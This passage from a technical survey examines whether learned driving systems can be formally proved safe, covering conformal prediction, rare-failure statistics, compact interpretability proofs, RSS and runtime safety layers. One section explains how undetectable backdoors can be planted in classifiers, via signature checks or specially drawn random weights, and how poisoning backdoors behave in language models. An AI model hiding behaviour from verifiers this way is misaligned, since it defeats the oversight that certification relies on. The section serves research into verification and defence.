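The rule also requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. This fails if other drivers react to the car in a new way. Suppose engineers recorded the nine errors with a cautious planner that waited for large gaps. A new planner relies on the 1.6 m circles to merge into smaller gaps, and some drivers brake or swerve in response. If this happens in half of all merges, and only 50% of the forecasts in those merges are within 1.6 m, overall coverage falls from 80% to 65%. The engineers could collect new errors and draw larger circles, but the planner would then drive differently and the reactions would change again.

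Weighted conformal prediction can correct for some kinds of shift by counting certain past errors more heavily. Suppose the three largest errors came from junctions, and the car will now meet junctions three times as often relative to other scenes. Each junction error counts three times, and the radius rises from 1.6 m to 2.9 m. This works only if engineers know how the frequencies have changed and the forecasts are as accurate as before in each type of scene. Reweighting the old errors doesn't help if drivers react differently to a new planner in the same scene.

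Engineers can instead assume that the shift changes the probability of any event by at most ε. Coverage then falls by at most ε, so if ε is 0.1 and they need 80% coverage, they can aim for 90%. In the example, this also gives a radius of 2.9 m. The assumption can allow for drivers' reactions, but someone has to justify the value of ε.

Adaptive methods enlarge the region after a miss and shrink it slightly after a success. Over a long period, the share of misses approaches δ no matter how other drivers react, but this guarantees nothing about any particular moment. For example, a method whose region covered the whole road four times out of five, and was empty the fifth time, would also achieve 80% coverage.

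Another option is to treat an entire drive, including everyone's reactions, as a single data point. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, do something similar for general systems that change over time, with or without a controller. They train a network V whose value is at most 0 in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state. If, for example, V is at least 5 in all unsafe states and rises by less than 0.1 per step, the system cannot become unsafe within 50 steps. They check the rise along sampled trajectories and calculate an upper limit on the probability that a new trajectory breaks the condition.

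The sampled trajectories must be independent and come from the same distribution as future ones. For a car, engineers would have to collect them with the final planner in the traffic where it will operate, and collect new ones if the planner or the traffic changes.

### One failure in a hundred million

Driving requires much lower failure probabilities than 20%. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, calculate that a car with a 0.1% chance of violating safety every ten seconds would do so about every three hours. They put the ten-second probability for human drivers below 10⁻⁷ and argue that automated systems need about 10⁻⁸ or less. At 10⁻⁸, a violation would occur once in about 32 years of continuous driving. The published guarantees they reviewed covered only probabilities of 0.1% or higher.

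They tested models of human uncertainty on highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorway traffic. The test conditions favored the models. Each test trajectory had close matches in the training data, so there was no distribution shift, and the models received the driver's target lane as input. They counted only errors in the first two seconds, because a planner would replan after that.

Many predictors assume that deviations from the forecast follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. This assumption was reasonably accurate for failure probabilities of 0.01 or more but highly inaccurate below that, and combining up to four Gaussians did not help. The region for a probability of about 10⁻⁷ also extended into the neighbouring lanes, so other cars could hardly have driven alongside. A bell curve describes drivers' behaviour poorly because they nearly always stay in their lane, but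 a few swerve unexpectedly.

Quantile regression learns directly which region contains a given share of the trajectories, without assuming a particular distribution. It did much better than the Gaussian model for probabilities above 0.1, but its accuracy also fell rapidly for rarer events. The lowest probability it could predict accurately fell in proportion as the amount of data grew. If this trend continued down to 10⁻⁸, engineers would need trillions of kilometres of driving data. All the cars and lorries in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

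The estimate is a long extrapolation, since the recordings are far too few to contain events that rare. But a known theorem supports the trend by showing that the number of examples needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to 1/δ. Conformal prediction similarly requires at least 1/δ − 1 past errors, or about 100 million for δ = 10⁻⁸. If each came from a separate ten-second stretch at 30 m/s, collecting them would take 30 million kilometres of driving, far less than trillions.

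The lower figure comes with a weaker guarantee, because conformal prediction averages over all situations, while Cheng, Murray and Burdick wanted accurate limits for each group of similar scenes. The radius would also equal the largest of 100 million errors, and a car that had to keep that far from every forecast position could hardly move in traffic. The method of Rickard and colleagues also needs data, since one cannot show from N sampled trajectories that failures are much rarer than one in N.

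Engineers often reach very low failure probabilities by combining independent parts. If two sensors each fail independently once in 10,000 cases, both fail once in 100 million. Cheng, Murray and Burdick argue against assuming such independence when predicting people. If a driver swerves without warning, two predictors trained on similar data will probably both be wrong.

One proposal is to combine learned forecasts with rules that other road users must obey. For example, a driver may not pretend to yield to a merging car and then speed up to hit it. Such a rule lets a proof exclude dangerous behaviour without data on how rare it is, but the guarantee no longer applies if someone breaks the rule.

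## Is a general, closed-form proof a coherent goal?

Faster verifiers and better data would weaken many of the objections so far, but not the claim by Ullrich and colleagues that a general, closed-form solution "appears contradictory". Their survey names it as a merit of AI that it imitates a system's behaviour from data, so that nobody has to model the explicit relationships. A proof would seem to need those same relationships. They leave the argument there, but a fuller version would run like this:

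1. Engineers use learning where nobody can write down how the output should depend on the input.
2. A proof that a network is fully correct has to state that dependence.
3. So wherever someone could state such a proof, there was hardly any need for learning.

The conclusion is too strong, because people can often state a relation without having a fast way to compute it. "The output is the smallest prime factor of the input" is a complete specification, but finding that factor can take far too long for a large number. Learning can also help when the relation is known but large, as with the ACAS Xu networks, which replace a very large table of advisories. For camera images, nobody has stated the relation, so the argument does count against a proof of full correctness.

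A safety property can be much simpler than the function that has to satisfy it. For example, the rules of chess define which moves are legal, so a proof that a learned chess program makes only legal moves would not have to specify the best move in every position, which nobody can write down. Likewise, an engineer can require that a planned path never needs harder braking than the tyres allow, or that an aircraft collision-avoidance network never advises a turn towards a nearby aircraft, without describing the whole function.

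Some safety properties, such as "the path avoids every pedestrian", look simple, but stating this one formally for camera images requires a definition of a pedestrian, which we lack. The argument therefore applies to full correctness and to safety properties that depend on what an image shows. It applies only weakly to limits on the output, or to properties of networks whose inputs are measured distances and speeds.

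Ullrich and colleagues add that the definition of the goal is open to question. A "general formal proof" could mean at least four things: one theorem that covers all networks and tasks, an algorithm that decides every case, a formula that calculates risk from data and architecture, or a short proof that uses an understanding of one network.

### One theorem for all networks

A theorem that every neural network is safe would be false, because some networks are unsafe. For example, a network whose weights are all zero and whose final bias is set to full throttle will output full throttle for every input. A single definition of correct driving also can't cover every task. A car should keep left in Britain and right in France, so a network that gives the same answer in both countries must be wrong in one of them. If the goal is a proof that covers every network and every task, it is fair to call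 it contradictory.

Theorems with conditions avoid the contradiction. Suppose a program adds a last step that replaces any output above 2.5 with 2.5. The result never exceeds 2.5, and the one-line proof holds for any network of any size. The theorem behind randomised smoothing likewise holds for every classifier.

Both methods have drawbacks. The added step can only enforce a limit that is already available to the program. If the safe steering range depends on where a cyclist is, the system has to locate the cyclist first. Randomised smoothing has to estimate a probability again for every input. General theorems of this kind depend on a condition that someone must check for each system.

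### An algorithm that decides every case

Rice's theorem seems to rule out such an algorithm. Under the theorem, if some programs have a property that depends only on what they compute and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that property.

To see why, suppose a checker could determine whether any given controller will ever output full throttle. For any program P, we could write a controller that runs P to the end and then outputs full throttle. This controller outputs full throttle exactly when P finishes, so the checker could also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs.

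This argument depends on programs that might run forever. A fixed feedforward network, in which data pass through each layer once, performs the same finite number of operations for every input and then stops, so it cannot contain a P that might never finish. For a ReLU network on bounded inputs, branch and bound always reaches an answer, at least with exact arithmetic. An even simpler method for any feedforward network on a digital computer is to try every input, since there are only finitely many bounded inputs with a fixed number of digits.

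Trying every possible input is infeasible in practice. Even the grey runway images of 8 × 16 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, allow 256¹²⁸ combinations, or about 10³⁰⁸. A general algorithm exists, so the goal is coherent, but the complexity results suggest that a fast one is unlikely.

Rice's theorem becomes relevant again if a system can run without limit, for instance by writing reasoning text of any length with unlimited memory. Even then, it only rules out a checker that works for all programs, so people can still prove properties of a particular program, as the seL4 team did.

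### A formula for the risk

Learning theory comes closest to a closed-form proof. A generalisation bound uses a model's errors on its training data to give an upper limit on how often it will be wrong on new data. A simple version assumes that training picks one function from H candidates fixed before the data is seen, and that this function makes no errors on m independent examples.

A function with an error rate above ε survives m examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). The probability that any such function on the list survives is therefore at most He^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small number δ gives the bound. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error rate of the chosen function is at most

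(ln H + ln(1/δ))/m.

A network with W parameters of 32 bits each can represent at most 2^(32W) functions, so ln H is about 22W. For an ACAS Xu network with 13,000 parameters, this is roughly 288,000. With δ = 0.001 and 100 million examples, the bound on the error rate is 0.29%. With 100,000 examples it is 290%, which researchers call vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

Driving models are much further from a useful result. For a network with 11 billion 16-bit parameters, trained on 80,000 hours of driving divided into 28.8 million ten-second clips, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 4,200 even if the network made no errors on any clip. A bound above 1 is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

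More refined formulas replace ln H with the VC dimension d, which measures how flexible a family of functions is. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives the standard version, in which the required number of examples grows at most in proportion to

(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε,

and notes that this is loose for networks as large as current language models. There is also a nearly matching lower limit. For any learning method, some task requires on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples. A formula that considers only the architecture and the amount of data has to allow for that task, so nobody can make it much tighter.

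Tighter bounds have to use more information about the training or its result. PAC-Bayes bounds, for example, depend on how far training moved the network from a starting point chosen before seeing the data. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used this approach for small networks that sort handwritten digits into two classes. Their error bounds were about 16–22%, while the measured error was about 3%. Earlier bounds for such networks had been vacuous, so this was a breakthrough, but the bounds are still far too loose for driving.

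An ordinary test on new data gives a tighter bound than any of these formulas. If the network is already fixed, the list contains one function, so ln H is zero. With no failures on 28.8 million new, independent clips, the bound would be 6.9/28,800,000, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, regardless of the architecture. That is still 24 times higher than the 10⁻⁸ that Cheng, Murray and Burdick consider necessary, and clips from the same drive are not independent.

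Closed-form guarantees for learned systems exist, but they bound the average error rate on data like the training data. They don't cover every input in a set, and they no longer apply if the roads or the drivers change.

### A short proof based on understanding

A person who knows why a network works might prove something about it without checking every case. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is research into which algorithm a trained network has learned.

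They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and a different random start, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to test them all. On average, the networks got 99.92% right.

The team found that the networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates. They turned this understanding into 102 proof strategies, each of which calculates a lower limit on a network's accuracy over all inputs:

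| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers as one group | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared numbers | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |

The second row improves on the first by a factor of about four million, which is possible because attention computes a weighted average. To cover the input (50, 12, 7, 30), the proof checks simpler inputs such as (50, 12, 12, 30) and (50, 7, 7, 30), which have the same largest and last numbers. If the network is right on all the simpler inputs, it must also be right on the original input.

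Shorter proofs gave weaker results because they relied on worst-case assumptions more often. Suppose an output is the sum of two parts, 10y and −10y, where y is 0 or 1. The sum is always 0, but minimizing each part separately gives 0 and −10, which proves only that the sum is at least −10. The correction in the table moves the average effect of a shared number such as y from one part to the other before taking the minimum, which doubled the proved accuracy.

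The main obstacle was noise. Attention in these networks depends on a product of several matrices, and one simple pattern in this product is about 620 times stronger than the next. Ignoring the rest of the product causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

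A lower limit on accuracy is also not a formal proof of safety. At 99.92% accuracy, an average network gets about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs wrong, so no proof could show that these networks are always right.

### Extending compact proofs

Later studies applied the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examined transformers that add two numbers, a and b, and return the remainder after division by 59. These transformers have a ReLU layer, which the networks of Gross and colleagues lacked. The team found that each unit in this layer contributes roughly a thin rectangle under a curve, so the layer approximates an integral. The integral equals ⅔cos(k(a + b − c)) for a fixed frequency k, which is largest when the candidate answer c is correct. The approximation error depends on how the rectangles are spaced, so a program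 can bound it without running the layer on every pair of numbers. The program's running time grows only in proportion to the number of parameters.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used compact proofs to settle a disagreement between two earlier papers, which had given incompatible explanations of networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Neither explanation led to a useful accuracy bound. The 2024 paper's own explanation led to a proof that ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The bound was lower for the other 55%, so either the explanation or the proof was incomplete.

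Compact proofs may currently be more useful for testing explanations than for certifying products. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and consider compact proofs promising. Jaburi also worked on the group-operation paper, so the assessment is not independent. But the reasoning is sound, because an explanation that misses much of what a network does usually gives a poor bound.

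Writing a new proof by hand for every network and task has limited this research. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes an automatic method for turning any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activity in many layers of a model with one shared list of features. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the method gave informative bounds for single ReLU-type layers but only vacuous ones for the whole model.

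The reason is again that errors build up. At each layer, the proof multiplies the error bound from the previous layer by the most that the layer can magnify an error, then adds a new error. If each layer can double an error and adds 0.01, the bound after ten layers is already about 10. AI systems could write the proofs instead of people, but they would still need a reason why the real errors stay small.

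Other researchers use neural network verifiers to check explanations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches image networks for small subnetworks that provably agree with the full network throughout a range of inputs. For language models, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* tests the simpler networks that researchers use to label what a layer is doing. For one layer of GPT-2, only two or three of the 20 most active labels provably remained when synonyms could replace the words of a sentence. Replacing a single word changed GPT-2's own prediction in 21% of cases, which partly explains this result. A description that changes this easily is a weak basis for a proof about many inputs.

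### Networks that hide what they do

Compact proofs require understanding how a network works, which a dishonest supplier could make practically impossible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to build a classifier that behaves normally but contains a backdoor. Anyone with the secret key can slightly change any input to get whatever answer they want.

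One construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The supplier adds a signature check to the network, so that it gives the attacker's answer whenever the least significant digits of an input contain a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient test that only runs the network can find a single input on which it differs from the original. This requires only that secure signatures exist. The backdoor can survive further training, but a person who reads the weights might notice the check.

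A stronger construction applies to certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The supplier follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data, but draws the random numbers from a specially designed distribution. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from an honestly produced network, even with access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For networks with one hidden ReLU layer, it assumes that finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random graph is hard. These assumptions are widely held but unproved, and all of them would fail if P equalled NP.

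Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. Suppose a training method produces robust networks, and a fast, sound verifier usually certifies them. If the method allowed an undetectable backdoor, the verifier would have to certify the backdoored networks about as often, because otherwise it could be used to detect them. But every input to a backdoored network has a nearby input that produces a different answer, so those certificates would be false and the verifier would not be sound. So no fast, sound verifier can regularly certify networks from a training method that allows undetectable backdoors.

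Existing certificates still hold. If a sound verifier proves that no change of up to 2/255 alters the network's answer for an image, no backdoor works within that distance of the image. The roadblock limits which networks a verifier can handle, though a verifier with unlimited time could still find the backdoor. A carmaker can reduce the risk by training the network itself or supplying the random numbers.

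According to Kaneko, a backdoor cannot have this cryptographic protection if the attacker can only add mislabelled examples to the training data. The model has to learn the secret rule from the labels, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn it too. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. However, the defender's examples must include inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a carmaker may not have any until something goes wrong.

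### Estimates instead of proofs

If proofs about large networks fail because they rely on worst-case reasoning, one response is to drop the worst-case assumption. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes heuristic arguments, which reason step by step like a proof but produce a best estimate that later arguments may revise. Their main tool is to treat two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection.

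They illustrate this with twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2. About one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs, or 5,200 below a million. Accounting for known connections between the two, such as the fact that x + 2 is odd if x is odd, raises the estimate to about 6,900, and the actual number is 8,169. The estimate is easy to obtain because it includes only the connections that someone has noticed, while a proof has to rule out all others.

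The same reasoning can fail badly. It also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one number in each pair must be even. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a formal system for such estimates should have, including consistency with ordinary proofs. In 2022 they knew of no system that had all six and left finding one as an open problem.

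For neural networks, estimates are attractive because they can cover very rare events. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the three researchers developed the idea, gives an example in *Competing with sampling*. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure it, but about 3 million are enough to estimate the three conditions separately.

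That example depends entirely on the three conditions being independent, which Cheng, Murray and Burdick warned against assuming on the road. If one swerving driver can cause all three at once, the real probability may be close to one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. A heuristic argument can take this into account once someone points it out, but until then the estimate understates the risk.

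Since 2025, ARC has pursued the more specific goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as random testing does with the same amount of computation. The method may use an explanation of the network's structure, and this explanation can be as large as the network and incomprehensible to people. Compact proofs, by contrast, require a person to understand the network first.

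ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports the first major result, from May 2026. The result applies to plain layered networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) explains the method, which starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates approximate statistics of the values in each layer. It resembles bound propagation but tracks how likely the values are instead of how extreme they can get.

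The earlier example, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows how this works. If both inputs independently follow a standard bell curve, their sum and difference each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of √2. The average of ReLU over such a curve is √2/√(2π), or 0.56, so we can calculate that the average of f is 1.13 without running the network. In deeper layers, the values no longer follow an exact bell curve, so the method adds corrections.

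For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched random testing's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations. With a similar amount of computation, it could also estimate the probability of events 100 times rarer than random testing could measure, sometimes with an error below 30%.

The method doesn't yet work for trained networks, which have specific connections between units that networks with random weights lack. When ARC announced a public competition on the problem, it described good estimates as challenging even for tiny trained networks. An ARC researcher wrote in June 2026 that the team did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find this learned structure and use it in an estimate.

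The same researcher expects that finished weights won't be enough in the worst case, because cryptographic methods could disguise a network so well that examining it reveals only its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore wants to observe networks during training and record structure as it forms. A carmaker could do this for a network it trains itself, but for a backbone network that arrives already trained, it would need the supplier to have kept such a record.

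## Can the proof be moved to a simpler part of the vehicle?

A carmaker that cannot prove anything useful about a planner can add a small component that limits what the planner may do, and prove only that component safe. The proof doesn't depend on the planner's size, attention layers or training data, and it still holds after the planner is fine-tuned. This would avoid most of the obstacles that Ullrich and colleagues name. But the component needs a rule for telling safe commands from dangerous ones and correct information about the road.

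### A rule for following distance

The best-known set of such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns common-sense principles, such as "do not hit someone from behind", into formulas. Its aim is only that the car never causes a crash, since no car can stop others from driving into it.

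For a car following another, RSS considers the worst case. The lead car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at a rate B. The car behind needs a response time ρ before it brakes, and until then it may even be accelerating at a rate a. After that it brakes at a rate of at least b. If the rear car starts at speed v and the lead car at speed w, the smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

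or zero if this is negative.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, the response time is 1 second, and the rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that second. It can then brake at 4 m/s² or more, while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. During the response time, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 m and reaches 22 m/s. It needs another 22²/8 = 60.5 m to stop. The lead car stops within 20²/16 = 25 m. The safe gap is therefore

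20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m,

or about 2.8 seconds of driving.

When the gap shrinks to this limit, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The gap was just large enough when this response began, so the cars cannot touch during it. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small, so the proof covers a drive of any length. On an ordinary multi-lane road, the car can calculate the limit for each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest one, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles.

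In *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), Strauss and Mitsch checked the following-distance proof with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. Their key invariant is that if both cars braked now, the rear car would stop behind the lead car. They also generated controller code from the verified model in steps that preserve the proof.

### What the theorem takes for granted

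The theorem shows that a car that responds correctly will not run into the car ahead if the assumptions hold, but it does not show that the sensors measure the distance correctly. If the car in the example measures 56.5 m when the true gap is 51.5 m, in the worst case it hits the lead car at 6.3 m/s. If the distance is right but wet brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of 4, it hits the lead car at 11 m/s, or 40 km/h.

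*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists many ways the assumed braking rates can be wrong. Overheated brakes, worn tyres, ice and downhill slopes weaken the car's own braking, and in a bend the tyres need part of their grip for turning. The lead car may also have better tyres or brakes than assumed.

Engineers could choose very cautious values, but this quickly increases the gap the car must keep. The car in the example would need 117 m if it could count on braking at only 2 m/s², or 81.5 m if it had to assume that the lead car could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set reasonable values. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain (the conditions for which the system is designed) into narrow sets, such as dry, level roads, and proving safety for each one. The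 car then has to recognise which set it is in, and the proof does not establish how often the car gets this wrong.

The formula can also give too small a gap when the rear car has the better brakes, because the original derivation assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the lead car. If we swap the braking rates in the example, the formula gives a safe gap of only 1.25 m. In the first second the rear car covers 21 m and the lead car 18 m, so the rear car gains 3 m and they collide. The corrected formula that Koopman and colleagues derive gives 7.5 m.

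Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address sensing errors through redundancy, using at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object. They calculate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support a claim of one fatality per billion hours. The calculation assumes that the subsystems fail independently, which is doubtful when heavy snow or spray affects several sensors at once.

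Strauss and Mitsch also generate monitors that compare the observed motion with the model and detect when the proof no longer applies. Such a monitor can detect weak brakes, but possibly only once the car is braking hard and already needs more distance to stop than the model allowed for.

### A simple fallback for a complex controller

In runtime assurance, a simple, analysable component checks a complex one during operation and overrides it when needed. The classic form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha introduced. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) describes its three parts: a complex controller, such as a learned planner, that normally drives; a simple controller that can bring the car to safety; and a decision module that switches between the two.

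The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent a crash. In the example, it must switch when the gap reaches 56.5 m. If it waited until 50 m, even a perfect fallback could not prevent a crash in the worst case. RSS fits this pattern well because the module can use its distance formula to determine when to switch and its prescribed braking as the fallback. Eberhart and colleagues prove such combinations safe while treating the complex controller as a black box.

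They also prove a version with two fallbacks for a car that has to pull over. If the other vehicles keep a constant speed, the first fallback avoids collisions and brings the car to its stopping place. If another vehicle changes speed, the second fallback takes over and guarantees only that there is no collision.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, 2026) applies the idea to obstacles that a learned planner overlooks. Its checker finds obstacles without a neural network, using geometric rules to group measurements from a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). Earlier work showed that this method is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. Engineers can use this result to calculate a top speed at which the car can always stop in time.

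An earlier design, Perception Simplex, made the car brake to a full stop even for some objects beside its lane. Synergistic Simplex uses the learned planner's estimate of the lane boundaries to avoid this. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores the rest.

Safety standards normally forbid a checker from relying on unverified output from a neural network. Bansal and colleagues prove that an exception is possible if the output comes from a function that neither feeds into the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. The checker must not use anything the detector depends on, because if both use a preprocessing step that wrongly deletes a fallen tree from the data, both may miss the tree.

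The team tested the design in the CARLA simulator with TransFuser++, an end-to-end planner. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the planner's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each combination ten times. With an obstacle in the car's lane, the planner alone crashed every time, while both Simplex designs stopped the car every time. With an obstacle in the neighbouring lane, the planner alone finished all ten routes, Perception Simplex finished one, and Synergistic Simplex finished seven. Completed routes took about 15 seconds with either Simplex design and 10.5 seconds with the planner alone.

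The design can also pass information about the missed obstacle to a planner, which can then plan a new path before the checker intervenes. TransFuser++ cannot take this input, so the team tested the feature with another planner in the nuPlan simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 routes.

The guarantee applies only if the sensors work, the lane boundaries are right, and obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. Lane and obstacle detection also use the same sensor data, so confusing roadworks could cause errors in both at once. The paper's analysis shows that such simultaneous errors can make Synergistic Simplex riskier than Perception Simplex, though no riskier than the planner alone.

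### Safety layers on end-to-end planners

Guan and colleagues think practical end-to-end stacks will probably need runtime limits of this kind. Researchers have built several, but most use the planner's own perception instead of a separate detector.

For example, *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds a guard to TransFuser v6, a planner that uses cameras, lidar and radar, without changing the planner's weights. Just before a command reaches the car, five rules limit it. They cover obstacles on the planned path, speed, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. The obstacle rule uses a stopping distance similar to that of RSS. If a command breaks a limit, the guard replaces it with the nearest permitted one.

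The team tested the guard in CARLA on 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses objects and layouts like those in training and the other uses unfamiliar ones.

| Share of routes | Planner alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without failure, familiar scenes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Completed without failure, unfamiliar scenes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
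| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collision with another vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Collision with part of the road layout | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard prevented only about half of the collisions with pedestrians and fixed structures, so it does not guarantee safety. Each rule comes from a physical formula, but the formulas are reliable only if the positions and speeds they receive are accurate. In one case, the planner accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard stopped the car because radar detected something solid. Without the radar, the guard would have relied on the same incorrect data about the scene as the planner.

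The guard also uses the planned path to determine which obstacles are relevant, so it depends on the plan it is supposed to check. If the path bends around an obstacle, the guard checks a narrower corridor so that it does not block a sensible manoeuvre.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Planning with Physics-informed Safety Controller for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, give their safety layer more freedom by letting it steer around obstacles and depart from the network's path. Their system reached a driving score of 90.7 on 42 simulated routes, compared with 81.1 for InterFuser, an earlier system they trained on the same data. The score multiplies route completion by a factor that falls with each infraction.

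The benefit of the controller depended on how well the network perceived its surroundings. Replacing a conventional controller with the new one raised the score by 9.2 points when the network used a better method for processing lidar data, but by only 2.1 when it used a simpler method. The controller also has no safety proof. It penalizes closeness to an obstacle but weighs that penalty against others, such as the one for leaving the planned path, so it doesn't enforce a strict minimum distance.

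A layer cannot respond to something absent from its input. The layer in *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) reads the planner's map of the scene, which does not contain cyclists. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) likewise states that any runtime check that uses a stack's own predictions inherits their limitations.

A separate detector would avoid much of this dependence, but it can't provide all the information the checker needs. The lidar method of Bansal and colleagues establishes that something is in the way without identifying it, and it cannot tell whether a traffic light is red. To check a rule about red lights, the checker would need a camera and some way to interpret the image, which again raises the problem of specifying and verifying image recognition.

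### The cost of caution

A car that brakes without a reason delays its passengers and may surprise the driver behind. Under RSS, that driver would normally be responsible for a collision, but people could still be hurt.

False alarms can be frequent even if each check is very reliable. Suppose a checker examines the road ten times a second and wrongly orders a stop once in a million checks. It performs 36,000 checks an hour, so the car would stop for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving. Requiring a second detection a tenth of a second later would remove many of these stops but lengthen the response time. In the RSS example, raising the response time from 1 to 1.1 seconds increases the safe gap from 56.5 to 59.8 m.

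Cautious limits also reduce performance on familiar roads. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark of situations that the planner handles well, the guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%. They argue that scores should treat a cautious stop very differently from a collision. This is reasonable, but a taxi that often fails to reach its destination would still be hard to sell.

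A less cautious safety filter leaves less room for error if its assumptions are false. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, demonstrate this with a small simulated racing car. Their filter limits how quickly the car may approach the track boundary. A cautious setting lets the distance to the boundary shrink by at most 8% per step, and a permissive setting by at most 55%. Without a filter, the learned driver crashed in 45 of 60 laps on unfamiliar tracks. It never crashed with either setting, as the theory predicts, and was a second faster per lap with the permissive one.

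Borquez and Fisac then reduced the tyres' grip by over 40% without giving the filter this information, so the theory no longer applied. The permissive setting led to 10 crashes in 60 laps, and the cautious one still led to none. A third version became more cautious wherever the track looked unfamiliar to the learned driver. It also completed all 60 laps, half a second faster per lap than the cautious setting. Its measure of unfamiliarity could not detect low grip, but the filter worked because the sharp corners that looked unfamiliar were also where grip mattered most. On a familiar road with black ice, such a filter might stay permissive.

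### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

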